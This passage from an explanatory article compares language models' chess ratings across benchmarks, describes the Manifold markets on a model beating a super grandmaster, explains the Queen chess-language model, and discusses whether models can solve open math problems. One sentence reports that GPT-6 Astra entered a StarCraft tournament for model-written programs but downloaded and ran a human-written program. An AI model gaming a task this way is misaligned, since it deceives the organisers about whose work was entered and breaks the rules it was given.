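| 10 | 1375 | 33 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Total | | 197 | 122.5 | 122.5 |

The model always had Black, which is a slight disadvantage, so the project adds 35 points and arrives at 758.

The standard error is 1/√(Σ E(1 − E) × (ln 10/400)²). An even game, with E = 0.5, adds 0.25 to the sum of E(1 − E), while a game that o3 has a 2% chance of winning adds only 0.02, so close games reduce the standard error the most. Over the 197 games the sum is about 27.3, which gives a standard error of 33 points and a 95% interval from about 693 to 823.

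That interval is too narrow, because the formula fits the results badly. The engine's rating rises by 500 points from level 1 to level 5, but o3's score fell only from 82% to 72%. The games against level 1 alone would give o3 a rating of about 546, and those against level 5 alone would give it about 948. Losses that don't depend on the opponent, such as timeouts, would produce this pattern. Even without such losses, o3 would not be a really strong player, because it scored only one point in 33 games against level 10.

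The method also cannot produce a rating when a model wins every game, because a higher rating would always fit the results better. The *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, the project's public ranking, leaves the rating blank in such cases, according to its notes.

The Lichess-scale leaderboard uses Glicko-2, which gives each rating a measure of uncertainty called the rating deviation. The 95% interval is the rating plus or minus 1.96 deviations. Liu and colleagues used the original Glicko system and matched players of similar, well-established strength, because such games reduce the deviation fastest. It still took about 30 games to bring a new player's deviation below 100, which leaves an interval almost 400 points wide.

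### Why o3 has such different ratings

The 758 comes from *LLM Chess* and the 1334 from the Lichess-scale leaderboard. The 1686 is an "estimated human rating" from the Game Arena on Kaggle, a data-science competition site, as reported in Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*. Liu and colleagues report a fourth figure, 1948. Two weak opponents appear in more than one of these tests, which makes the scales easier to compare.

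| Test | o3 | Random mover | Maia-1100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Chess* | 758 | −122 | not included |
| Lichess-scale leaderboard | 1334 | 400 | 1628 |
| Liu and colleagues | 1948 | 1524 | 2220 |

The first two ratings for o3 are 576 points apart, mostly because the two scales give the random mover, their weakest player, different ratings. o3 is 880 points above the random mover in one test and 934 above it in the other, a difference of only 54. This close match may be partly luck, because *LLM Chess* measured the random mover's rating of −122 in games against Dragon, while the leaderboard assigned it 400, the lowest rating that Lichess gives.

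Maia-1100 does the same for the 1948 rating. Maia-1100 is 294 points ahead of o3 on the leaderboard and 272 ahead in the games that Liu and colleagues ran. Their scale started every player at 1500 and had no fixed ratings to anchor it, so a rating near 1500 means little by itself. It also placed the weaker players closer together. The random mover is only 424 points behind o3 on that scale, less than half the gap in the other two tests.

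The setups differed as well. In *LLM Chess*, o3 had to work through the dialogue without seeing earlier moves, and it could lose on time. It also ran at low effort, writing about 1,900 tokens per move, compared with 5,000 at medium effort. The Lichess-scale leaderboard gives the model the board in two forms, along with the full list of moves and its own earlier reasoning. These differences should have helped o3 on the leaderboard, but the remaining 54-point difference is too small to show by how much. The 1334 rating is based on only 27 games and has an interval from 1079 to 1589.

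Kaggle's rating of 1686 for o3 is the hardest to explain, because the games were between language models and Chessdom doesn't describe how Kaggle converted the results to a human scale. The ranking within the tournament is better supported, because each pair of models played at least 40 matches. The runner-up, Grok, was rated 1395, so o3 would be expected to score about 84% against it.

### The surprise of 2023

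Until September 2023, most attempts to play chess with OpenAI's models went poorly. Slatton (2023) had hoped to build a bot rated about 1000 with GPT-4. Even with detailed prompts, descriptions of the board and written reasoning, GPT-4 lost badly to an engine that looked one move ahead. Others reported better results with the original ChatGPT. A forum post, *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, estimated its rating at around 1000 with the right prompt, and another experimenter got it to a rating of 1402 on Chess.com in 19 games.

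Then OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Slatton reported that it easily beat Stockfish level 4, which he put at 1700, and lost respectably to level 5, which he put at 2000. He therefore estimated its strength at about 1800. A note later added to the forum post gives a range of 1800 to 2000. Carlini, a casual player, lost to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but GPT-4 couldn't finish a game against him without making a few illegal moves. He connected gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to Lichess so anyone could play it, and tested it on several thousand puzzles. It solved one rated 2600 but missed others he considered trivial.

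Others reported that GPT models made many illegal moves, so for *Debunking the Chessboard* (2023) Acher ran hundreds of games with different models, prompts and engines. The Lichess-scale leaderboard now has 118 games by gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and rates it at 1643, with an interval from 1545 to 1741, a little above Maia-1100. The model's moves were legal at the first attempt 99.6% of the time. Its rating is lower than Slatton's estimate, but this doesn't show that Slatton was wrong, since that estimate was based on Stockfish's levels and the leaderboard's scale is based on Lichess players.

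Dynomight based the chat-format explanation on a November 2024 trial of 13 models against Stockfish's weakest setting. *Rauno's Shortform* raised two complications. First, Karvonen had found that GPT-4 lost many of its games to the older model by proposing illegal moves, so its results understated the quality of its legal moves. Second, the gap between versions with and without chat training was much smaller outside OpenAI's models, although it should have been the same everywhere if chat training always ruined chess.

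According to Willison, Dynomight then got GPT-4o to play almost as well as the 2023 model by giving it examples and having it repeat the whole list of moves before choosing the next one. GPT-4o therefore still had the ability after its chat training, but didn't show it when given an ordinary prompt.

Most chat models of 2024 played very badly in the ordinary setup. Maxim Saplin, who started LLM Chess, recorded no wins for them against the random player, even though a random player with White beats another random player about 10% of the time. Models that followed instructions better typically reached the 200-move limit and drew. Saplin concluded that language models could make moves but "cannot actually play chess", and suspected that the test might be as hard for them as ARC, a set of reasoning puzzles.

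### Reasoning models in 2025

In *LLM Chess*, o3 at medium effort won all 48 of its games against an opponent that moved at random. No model without reasoning training reached a score of 50%.

Kaggle's tournament in August 2025 had eight language models, from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. They received the game as text and had no tools and no check on their moves. o3 won the three-day exhibition, which drew the publicity, but the ratings came from a much larger number of games that weren't shown publicly. Chessdom pointed out that the main championship for chess engines requires an estimated rating of at least 3000, about 1,300 points above o3's.

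Liu and colleagues tested 13 models in more than 800 games, and none beat Maia-1100, a program of about average human strength on Lichess. Not knowing the rules was no longer the main problem for the best models. When asked which piece stood on a square and where it could go, o3 was right 98.5% of the time. But it fully solved only 55.6% of a set of Lichess puzzles, compared with 74.6% for Maia-1100. No other language model in the test exceeded 14%.

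They also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on chess conversations and games, and then rewarded it for moves that Stockfish rated highly. Training raised its rating from 1335 to 1776 when it was given a list of legal moves, which put it close to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without the list, the share of its moves that were legal rose from 10% to 88%. This supports Kreinin's suspicion that models were bad at chess partly because nobody had trained them for it. But the trained model was far behind Maia-1100 and solved only 10.5% of the puzzles, so a modest amount of training wasn't enough to make it a strong player.

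Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025), in *CHESSQA*, split chess knowledge into 3,500 questions of five kinds:

- rules and the position of the pieces
- recurring patterns such as pins and forks
- short tactics, where the model must find the best move
- judging which side is better and by how much
- choosing the right comment on a move

OpenAI's GPT-5 had the best overall score, 79.3%, with reasoning switched on. With reasoning off, it scored 44.0%. It also did much better on questions about the rules, answering 97% correctly, than on questions about which side stood better, where it got 40% and guessing among the five options would earn 20%.

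Among GPT-5's wrong answers, Wen and colleagues found imaginary pieces, mistakes about which moves were legal and false claims that a question had no answer. In other cases the analysis was sound but the model picked a different, worse move. Models did much better when the prompt spelled out where each piece stood, so some were evidently misreading FEN. A test that gives positions in FEN therefore partly measures how well a model reads the notation.

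Epoch AI's chess puzzles allow a direct comparison between models and people. The model receives a position in FEN, may write up to a million tokens, and must submit the one best move. When Epoch published the test in December 2025, the best model scored less than 40%. Five human players later tried 20 puzzles each.

| Player's rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 2400 (US Chess Federation) | 75% |
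| 2265 (US Chess Federation) | 50% |
| 2035 (US Chess Federation) | 75% |
| 1700 (US Chess Federation) | 47% |
| 2000 (Chess.com) | 40% |

All five players did better than the best model at launch, although their puzzles were slightly harder than average for AI models. The player rated 2035 scored as high as the one rated 2400 and higher than the one rated 2265. With 20 puzzles a score can easily be off by 20 percentage points, so a puzzle score doesn't translate into a rating. Epoch released a second version of the test in October 2026 and re-ran the models it could, but the new scores aren't exactly comparable with the old ones.

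### The ratings of 2026

The Lichess-scale leaderboard is the best single record of progress because it covers models from 2022 to November 2026, all tested under the same rules. The selection below gives each model's release date, and its reasoning effort if the leaderboard lists one.

| Released | Model | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 |
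| April 2025 | o3 | 1334 | 1079–1589 | 27 |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 345 | 223–468 | 48 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 (high) | 1430 | 1277–1582 | 39 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (high) | 1963 | 1813–2112 | 51 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (high) | 378 | 258–498 | 38 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 23 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
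| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |

For more than two years, no new general model on the leaderboard rated higher than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Gemini 3 Pro passed it in November 2025, with a rating about 1,600 points above that of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of the improvement came from making fewer illegal moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first attempt at a move was illegal 7% of the time, often enough to forfeit many games, compared with 0.3% for Gemini 3 Pro.

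Google's progress since then has been slower and harder to measure. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 65 points, far less than the uncertainty in either rating, though at medium effort it costs about a tenth as much per game. First place on a long list also tends to go to a model that has been lucky in a few games, and Gemini 4 Carbon has played only 13, with seven wins, five losses and one draw. The ratings based on about 60 games are lower, at 1996 for GPT-6 Astra and 2037 for Gemini 3.1 Pro at medium effort.

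OpenAI's models got worse at chess before they improved. GPT-5.5 rates between 378 and 523 depending on its reasoning effort, about the level of the random mover and more than 1,100 points below a model from 2023. More reasoning didn't help, since the low setting had the highest rating of the four. Illegal moves don't explain the low ratings, because 98.0% of GPT-5.5's moves at the low setting were legal, nearly the same as the 98.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which rates more than 1,300 points higher. Three months later, GPT-5.6 Sol's rating was again close to the 2023 model's.

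*ChessBench* cites nearly equal ratings for GPT-5.5 (1119) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (1149), but the Lichess-scale leaderboard puts them more than 1,500 points apart. A difference in scale can't explain this discrepancy, because it would shift both ratings together. The leaderboard's 181 games show that GPT-5.5 plays terribly in that setup, but perhaps only there. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro led the reasoning section of another leaderboard in April with 1869.

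By mid-November the Lichess-scale leaderboard had no rating for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Better results at other tasks would be a poor predictor of its rating, given what happened with GPT-5.5.

### Which levels general models have reached

The leaderboard converts its ratings to the FIDE scale using a survey of players with both Lichess and FIDE ratings. Gemini 4 Carbon's 2243 converts to about 2130, and the bottom of its interval to about 1825. Gemini 3.1 Pro at medium effort is also at about 1825, and GPT-6 Astra is at about 1760. These are the ratings of strong club players, though Gemini 4 Carbon may be at expert level.

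Even these estimates may be too high, for two reasons. The leaderboard's author expects models to do worse against people, who are better than engines at finding and exploiting a systematic weakness. The strongest anchor, Eubos, has won 63 of its 64 games on the list and drawn the other, so there is little evidence that Gemini 4 Carbon plays near the top of its interval.

The table covers general-purpose models without a chess engine. The expected scores against grandmasters assume that Gemini 4 Carbon's estimated FIDE rating of 2130 is right.

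| Level | Reached by December 2026? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legal play | Nearly | 99.5% of GPT-6 Astra's moves are legal at the first attempt, which still means at least one illegal attempt in about 18% of 40-move games |
| 1800 | Yes on Lichess, probably on the FIDE scale | Gemini 3 Pro was the first whose whole interval lay above 1800 on Lichess; Slatton's estimate would put the date in 2023 |
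| 2000 | Yes on Lichess, not settled on the FIDE scale | Gemini 4 Carbon's Lichess interval starts at 2038, but its FIDE equivalent could be as low as about 1825 |
| Grandmaster (about 2500 FIDE) | No | Gemini 4 Carbon is about 370 points short and should score 11% |
| Super grandmaster (2700 FIDE) | No | Gemini 4 Carbon is about 570 points short and should score 4% |

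## What counts as a language model beating a grandmaster

Forecasts about language models and grandmasters are usually about whether a model will win a game, rather than what rating it will reach. That leaves open what counts as a language model, what help it may have and what kind of game it must win. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market site, have argued over these questions since February 2023, when a user called MP opened the market on whether a language model will beat a super grandmaster by the end of 2028. The market had 2,174 forecasters by June 2026.

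### How the market acquired its rules

MP originally wrote a one-sentence question for the market, which would resolve YES if a large language model beat a player with a classical rating above 2700 "while playing blind chess by 2028". MP also planned to ignore games played for fun.

On 28 March 2023, MP conceded that the description was unclear, rewrote it and offered refunds to anyone who felt betrayed. MP now described the aim as finding out whether a general intelligence can play chess without having been created to do so. MP would judge whether a program was a language model by what its makers and the media called it, so a product marketed as a chess engine was unlikely to qualify. The model could write any amount of text while choosing a move, but it could use nothing beyond its own weights, the numbers set during training.

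This left it unclear whether extra chess training was allowed. A Manifold comment from about autumn 2024, apparently by MP, calls it a grey area and suggests that a model that can discuss only chess is really an engine. If a model beat the grandmaster Fabiano Caruana but didn't know the capital of France, the commenter wrote, "we see what we do". Another answer from late 2024, on a later copy of the page, requires "no chess-specific training". Taken literally, that would exclude GPT-4, because OpenAI had trained it on a collection of chess games.

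In January 2025 a trader complained that anyone could call a chess engine with a few chatbot functions an "LLM". MP replied on Manifold that a reputable outlet such as The Verge would have to call the program a language model. The trader didn't consider The Verge much of an authority. The rule also makes the outcome depend on which terms journalists use, and another trader later worried that the press might find a new name for reasoning models before 2029.

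The word "blind", which in chess normally means playing without sight of the board, caused more trouble. MP's June 2025 clarification required the players to communicate moves in standard notation, and some traders took this to mean that the grandmaster could still look at a board. Others pointed to earlier comments that neither side could. One trader on Manifold guessed that playing blind would lower a super grandmaster's playing strength from 2700 to about 2500. If so, a model with a FIDE rating of 2130 should score 11% against the grandmaster instead of 4%.

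Three more rulings followed within eight days in September 2025, allowing any time control, reasoning models, and models that run copies of themselves in parallel to examine different moves. On time controls, MP told Manifold traders that the market would have resolved YES if Magnus Carlsen had lost the blindfold game against ChatGPT that Chess.com had recently filmed. The ruling on copies was more contentious. One trader objected that a human player can't consult a hundred grandmasters during a game. Another thought a model consulting itself was more like a player daydreaming, and a third wanted to cap the cost of the computation instead of the number of copies.

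In December 2025, MP ruled out a model that writes a chess engine and uses it to play, explaining on Manifold that the market was about the chess ability of the model itself. A model may therefore search in its own words but may not write the search as a program and run it.

### The price and a rival set of rules

*Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023), on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, quoted a chess market, very probably this one, at 34%, and Alexander thought the chance was lower. The price on Manifold rose from 58% in September 2024 to 67% in January 2025, then fell to 53% in July. It was 56% in September, 43% in February 2026, 48% in March and 42% in June.

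The market fell from 67% to 42% even though general models got much better at chess over the same period. The highest rating on the Lichess-scale leaderboard rose from 1643 to 2178. Traders may have expected faster progress. In January 2025 one of them described the market as a countdown to the day a leading company trained a reasoning model on chess. Less time also remained, and some traders had begun to doubt that a suitable game would ever take place.

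A user called Bayesian opened a second market with the same title but different rules.

| Question | MP's market | Bayesian's market |
|---|---|---|
| Must the game be blind? | Yes | No |
| Time control | Any | Some limit is necessary, of at least 30 seconds |
| Copies of the model | Allowed | Allowed |
| Engines and the model's own code | Not allowed | Not allowed, and neither is a calculator |
| Extra training on chess | A grey area | Allowed if the model can also use a human language |
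| A separate chess network inside the model | No explicit rule | Not allowed |
| Restricting the output to legal moves | No explicit rule | Probably allowed |

The time limit came from a trader, Isaac King, who pointed out on Manifold that a model with unlimited time and copies could in theory explore every possible game. No computer could do this in practice, but a model that took a week over each move would still have an advantage that has little to do with chess understanding.

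Bayesian's market was at 62% in August 2025, and MP's was at 56% a month later. The optional blindfold might explain the difference, but only 73 people had traded in Bayesian's market, compared with about 1,900 in MP's.

### Strength and resolution can part

Because one win is enough, the market could resolve YES for a model much weaker than a super grandmaster. A model that scores 4% against such a player, for example, could win two games and draw four out of a hundred. With a 2% chance of winning each game, it would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of winning at least once in 50 games.

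The trader John Faben expected that even if language models surpassed super grandmasters, they would probably never publicly beat one who was playing blindfold. Faben argued that grandmasters play language models blindfold only because the models are bad and their illegal moves make entertaining videos. Once a model was good enough to win, a grandmaster would have no reason to accept the handicap. MP replied that Carlsen had just played a game that met the market's conditions. Another trader answered that Carlsen did so because losing was inconceivable.

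The second trader had the better argument. According to Slashdot's *ChatGPT Loses in a Game of Chess Against Magnus Carlsen*, Carlsen had already beaten ChatGPT that July without losing a piece, in a game he played out of boredom while travelling. A player who accepts such games for amusement might refuse one that could end in an embarrassing defeat. Even if a grandmaster agreed to play, the game might no longer count as blind if it were streamed with a board on screen for the audience.

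The price therefore combines two forecasts. Suppose a trader gives a 70% chance that some model will be strong enough by the end of 2028, and a 60% chance that, if so, a super grandmaster will play it under the right conditions and lose. Ignoring lucky wins by weaker models, the trader should value YES at 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, which was the price in June 2026. Traders could therefore expect a language model to reach grandmaster level even at a price of 42%. The need for a game under the right conditions may also explain some of the gap between this price and the 80% that Khoja gave, since Khoja's question doesn't mention blind play.

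Manifold's *Which of these Language Models will beat me at chess?* makes the market's creator the opponent, so nobody has to recruit a grandmaster to settle the question. In April 2026, traders gave a 78% chance that a model announced before 2029 would win. A win would only show that the model can beat that one player.

### Queen, a language model with a chess network inside

In October 2026, three researchers at Princeton released Queen, a system that is hard to classify under either set of rules. Queen recommends a move and explains it in English, and *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) calls it a "chess-language model". It is rated 2697, but one of its parts is a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero.

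That network has 240 million parameters. It represents a position as 64 lists of numbers, one for each square, and revises them in 15 successive layers. SmolLM3, a general language model with three billion parameters and 36 layers, writes the text. The researchers connected the two with a bridge of about 470 million parameters, which uses a method called cross-attention. In simplified form, it works like this:

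1. Leela's network processes the position, and the bridge receives the results from every layer.
2. SmolLM3 writes one token at a time. At 16 points among its layers, the bridge turns SmolLM3's current activity x into a query q, a list of numbers that stands for what to look up.
3. The bridge also computes a key k and a value v for each square from Leela's activity. It compares q with every key, and the softmax function turns the 64 scores q·k_s into a weight w_s for each square. A sentence about a knight on f6 might draw mainly on f6 and the squares around it.
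4. It adds the weighted average of the values to SmolLM3's activity: x′ = x + tanh(α) × Σ w_s v_s.

The number α starts at zero, so the bridge has no effect at first, and training gradually increases its effect. The early layers of Leela's network feed the early layers of SmolLM3, and the late layers feed the late ones. SmolLM3 so receives Leela's internal representation of the position but not the move Leela would play.

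The researchers first trained the bridge on questions with checkable answers, such as which pieces stand on the g-file or which pieces attack d5 after a given sequence of moves. They left both networks unchanged at this stage. The system correctly answered 99.97% of simple questions about the current board and 96% of the hardest ones, which were about attacks and legal moves in a future position. It then learned to write explanations by training on about 8,400 examples written by GPT-5.6 Sol, which brought it to a rating of 1782.

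Seven rounds of further training raised Queen's rating to 2697. In each round, Queen proposed three moves in a position and analysed the positions that would result. Another language model combined these analyses into a single explanation of the original position, and Queen trained on this explanation if Stockfish rated its main line above the old one. This is a verbal version of a standard method that gives a position the value of the best position the player can reach from it. Through this training, Queen learns to give in one analysis what would otherwise take several.

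| Player | Rating in the Queen study |
|---|---|
| Leela's network alone | 2987 |
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| Queen | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| Queen before the seven rounds | 1782 |

These ratings are on the Lichess scale, so Queen's 2697 is close to the strength of an ordinary grandmaster and falls short of the market's threshold of 2700 on the FIDE scale. Queen played 32 games, four against each of eight engines, for which the usual formula gives a standard error of about 83 points and a 95% interval from about 2535 to 2860. Even so, Queen's lead of almost 500 points over Gemini 3.1 Pro is far too large to be luck. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) points out that none of the opponents was human, and that the researchers set the scale using networks from the Leela family.

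Novaknown also reports that Queen drops from 2697 to 514 without the chess network, but those two ratings are not comparable. Bhaskar and colleagues trained a version that received a written list of the pieces instead of Leela's network, and tested it before the seven rounds, so its rating should be compared with 1782. It lost all 32 games, and 514 is the figure the study gives to a player with no points. A version that kept Leela's network but skipped the training questions also lost every game. On tactical puzzles, that version avoided a serious mistake on the first move in 1.3% of cases, compared with 9.7% for the version without Leela and 73.9% for the version with both. Leela's network therefore didn't help until SmolLM3 had been trained to interpret its output.

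The researchers also checked whether Queen merely repeats Leela's top move. In 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, Queen chose a different move 54% of the time. It isn't just copying, but the choice of move matters least in these positions, and Queen still relies on Leela's network to process the position. Queen is rated 290 points below that network and should score only about 16% against it.

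It's unclear whether Queen counts under MP's rules. Leela's network is part of Queen's weights, so Queen uses nothing outside them, but its designers built it to play chess, which MP's redefinition was meant to exclude. A trader had already raised an extreme version of this problem by asking about an engine translated by hand into the weights of a language model. The answer is clearer for Bayesian's market. In June 2025, sixteen months before Queen appeared, a trader asked about a system with one network that specialises in chess and isn't a language model, and another that is a language model below grandmaster level. Bayesian said it wouldn't count.

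Queen refutes the claim that a system that writes its moves as text, one token at a time, can never play at about grandmaster level. It doesn't refute Massaro's prediction, which was about what language models can learn for themselves. The result fits Marcus's argument fairly well, since the Princeton team got strong play by supplying the dependable model of the board that Marcus said was missing.

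### A transformer that learned from Stockfish

Two years before Queen, a team at Google DeepMind had reached a grandmaster-level rating with a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took ten million games from Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion examples. They trained their largest network, with 270 million parameters, to predict these estimates.

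The network divides winning chances from 0% to 100% into 128 bins. Given a position and a legal move, it assigns a probability p_i to each bin. The value of the move is the average Σ p_i z_i, where z_i is the winning chance that bin i represents. The program does this for every legal move and plays the one with the highest value, without searching through the opponent's possible replies.

The network had a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the ratings differ because people resign lost positions while programs play on, because the two groups' ratings aren't directly comparable, and because programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Opponents playing on mattered because the network was bad at finishing games. When it rated several moves as certain to win, it could switch between plans, so the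 team let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves if Stockfish also rated them all as winning.

This result refutes the claim that a transformer can't play strong chess without looking ahead, at least against people in fast games. It is weaker evidence against Hay's claim that chess is a search problem, because Stockfish searched extensively to produce the training data. It also isn't direct evidence about language models, because the network outputs a chance of winning and can't write text.

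Traders disagreed about how much indirect evidence DeepMind's result provides. One argued on Manifold that a company could get similar strength from a general model by making 0.01% of its training text annotated chess. The trader expected companies to train on several hundred trillion tokens, so the chess would take up a few tens of billions. DeepMind's 15.3 billion examples, at 79 tokens each, come to about 1.2 trillion tokens, although many of them repeat the same position. The proposal may need more chess than the trader thought, but it doesn't need a new kind of network. A conversational model trained this way would refute Massaro's prediction, and it would probably satisfy Bayesian's rules if it then beat a super grandmaster. It would fall into the grey area under MP's rules.

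### A model that writes its own engine

A general model with access to a computer could write a chess engine, run it and play the moves it returns. Neither market would count such a win, which would be a feat of programming. It would refute anyone who said that a chatbot could never beat a grandmaster by any means, but Hay had already predicted that ChatGPT could probably win if it were allowed to write code.

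The distinction between writing out a search and writing a program is less arbitrary than it looks. In 2024 a trader remarked on Manifold that, with unlimited time, a model could work through an engine's code by hand and so wouldn't need to be good at chess. MP's rules permit this, and a model that did it would technically refute Massaro while confirming the view that language models have no talent for the game. But the number of positions a model can examine may not be the main obstacle to playing well by written search. In the Queen study, Stockfish had a rating of 2597 when limited to 1,000 positions per move, and 2838 with 3,000. A reasoning model can cover about 2,000 positions in 20,000 tokens, but it is less accurate than Stockfish at judging each position and choosing which ones to examine.

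The ban on engines will be hard to enforce if outsiders can't see what a commercial model does before it answers. One trader predicted that by 2028 the leading models would be so closely tied to other software that nobody could tell whether one had used Stockfish. In a similar case, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026), GPT-6 Astra entered a StarCraft tournament for programs written by language models, then downloaded a leading human-written program and ran that instead.

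## Why language models were said to be unable to solve open problems

The doubts about chess concerned particular faults, such as illegal moves and shallow search. The main doubt about mathematics was broader. Nobody has written down the answer to an open problem, so a system that can only reproduce what it has read would fail at all of them. Bubeck told Castelvecchi that the fundamental obstruction people suspected in 2025 was that language models "could never go beyond their training data". Several well-known researchers had said something close to this, though few of them predicted anything about theorems.

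### Who said so at the time

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the argument most clearly. In Big Technology Podcast's *Why Can't AI Make Its Own Discoveries?* (19 March 2025), the host asked why AI had not made a single discovery despite memorising so much human knowledge. LeCun answered that language models retrieve answers that fit the statistics of their training text, and that "in their purest form, they really are incapable of inventing new things". He expected a different kind of AI system to solve new problems eventually, and said a language model might only turn that system's thoughts into words. In a Paris talk that February, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he had said such a system would need mental models of the world learned from sensory input, a consistent memory, and the ability to plan and reason.

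LeCun's criticism also covered reasoning models, which the words "in their purest form" might seem to exempt. He told Big Technology Podcast that getting a model to write out its working helped to a surprising extent but produced no real reasoning. An open problem solved by a reasoning model therefore counts against what he said.

Bubeck had argued the other side in two public debates. Simons Institute's *Debate* (2024), held on 5 December 2024, was on the motion that current methods of scaling language models were enough to generate the new proof techniques needed for major open conjectures. The motion's example was P ≠ NP, the conjecture that for some problems a computer can check a solution quickly but cannot find one quickly. Tom McCoy of Yale University opposed the motion, but this is weaker evidence of McCoy's opinion than an article would be, because speakers in a formal debate have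 to take a side. The motion also covered only the methods of 2024, so McCoy could have opposed it and still expected later methods to succeed.

In March 2025 Bubeck debated the linguist Emily Bender, who with several co-authors had introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" for language models in 2021. According to Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender argued that the models learn only the form of words, and that output resembling reasoning shows only how closely a model fits its training data. Her claim was about understanding, and in the museum's account she made no prediction about mathematics. Bubeck thought language models might achieve mathematical breakthroughs, but that people would not accept them until they fully understood what the models had found.

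LeCun had become more categorical by December 2025. In The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), he said of the plan to reach superintelligence by training language models further, "It's just never going to work." His prediction was about superintelligence, however, so a language model could prove many theorems without refuting it.

### What recombination can and cannot produce

According to one argument, language models can't solve open problems because they can only remix existing text. A model learns patterns from its training data, and everything it writes is a combination of those patterns, but the solution to an open problem must contain something that isn't in the data. This last premise is weak because every part of the solution may already be in the literature, even though the complete solution is not.

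All proofs are recombinations in one sense, because they build on axioms and earlier theorems. Suppose a field has 1,000 known techniques, and a problem can be solved by applying five of them in the right order. There are 1,000^5, or 10^15, possible sequences, and nearly all of them fail. Nobody has tried more than a tiny fraction, so a person or program that finds the right one has discovered something, even though each technique was already known.

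Evidence from early 2026 fits this account. Scientific American reported that language models had often combined existing theorems, in dialogue with mathematicians, to find new or better solutions to Erdős problems. Castelvecchi wrote that the systems were mostly rehashing techniques from the literature, but described an exception, Problem 1196, which Erdős posed in 1966. People who had worked on it began by restating it in terms of probability, whereas GPT left it in its original form. The mathematician Terence Tao said that GPT's solution implicitly established a link between whole numbers and probability.

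A model can also solve cases it has not seen before, as Karvonen's chess network showed. In multiplication, for example, there are about 8.1 × 10^17 pairs of nine-digit numbers. LeCun estimated that large models train on up to 10^14 tokens. Even if every token were the answer to a different multiplication, the data would cover only about one pair in 8,000. A model that reliably multiplies such numbers by writing out the long multiplication must therefore be using a method rather than recalling answers.

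Demski cited a related experiment on whether models can infer facts that no single document states. Researchers trained a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris, and it used this to answer other questions. Demski conceded that the test was artificial, since people already knew the answer, and that it left open whether models combine scattered information into knowledge that nobody has.

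A narrower version of the argument is harder to answer: some mathematics advances through new concepts, and it is hard to see how anyone would find these by rearranging old techniques. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, asking whether a language model could invent the notion of a scheme or a perfectoid space, two ideas that changed algebraic geometry. He added "Could I? Could you?" and said this was a high bar that a model need not clear to be useful. Li and Litt's *Daniel Litt* (September 2026) still listed theory building and finding the right questions among the things that models struggle with.

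LeCun had also ranked asking the right question first among research skills, ahead of turning it into equations and solving them. But with an open problem, someone has already asked the question. The narrower argument is therefore a reason to expect failure only on problems that need a new theory, and mathematicians often can't tell which problems those are until someone has solved them.

### Training on answers that a machine can check

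LeCun's other objection, like Hay's about chess, was that language models can't search. In an October 2024 interview with Shaastra, *The future of AI is not LLMs*, he said that reasoning means searching among possible answers for as long as the problem requires. One remedy is to have the model write many answers and let a separate system pick a good one. LeCun compared this to writing a program by producing more or less random instructions and testing the results.

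The strength of the comparison depends on how often an attempt succeeds. If each attempt is right with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a billion, 3,000 attempts have about a 0.0003% chance of success, and LeCun is right that the method is hopeless. If p is one in a thousand, the chance rises to about 95%. The method becomes practical if training can raise p.

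Mathematics allows this kind of training because a program can often judge the answers. Benjamin Skuse, in *When the Stochastic Parrot Spoke for Itself… and Flew Away*, describes how Google DeepMind trained its system AlphaProof:

1. The researchers assembled a large bank of questions, many written by people, from easy to hard.
2. The system made several attempts at each question.
3. Software graded the attempts, without human help.
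4. The researchers trained the system further on the correct attempts and repeated the process.

In step 4 the system learns from its own successes, so it isn't limited to solutions that people have published. Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton, gave this reply at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum in 2025, where he said that the parrot description had stopped fitting the leading models in 2023. His other explanation, according to Physics World, was that AI is "basically tireless". According to a passage that Willison quotes, language models that companies trained this way learned to break problems into intermediate calculations and to revise their attempts until something worked, and most of the progress of 2025 came from longer training of this kind.

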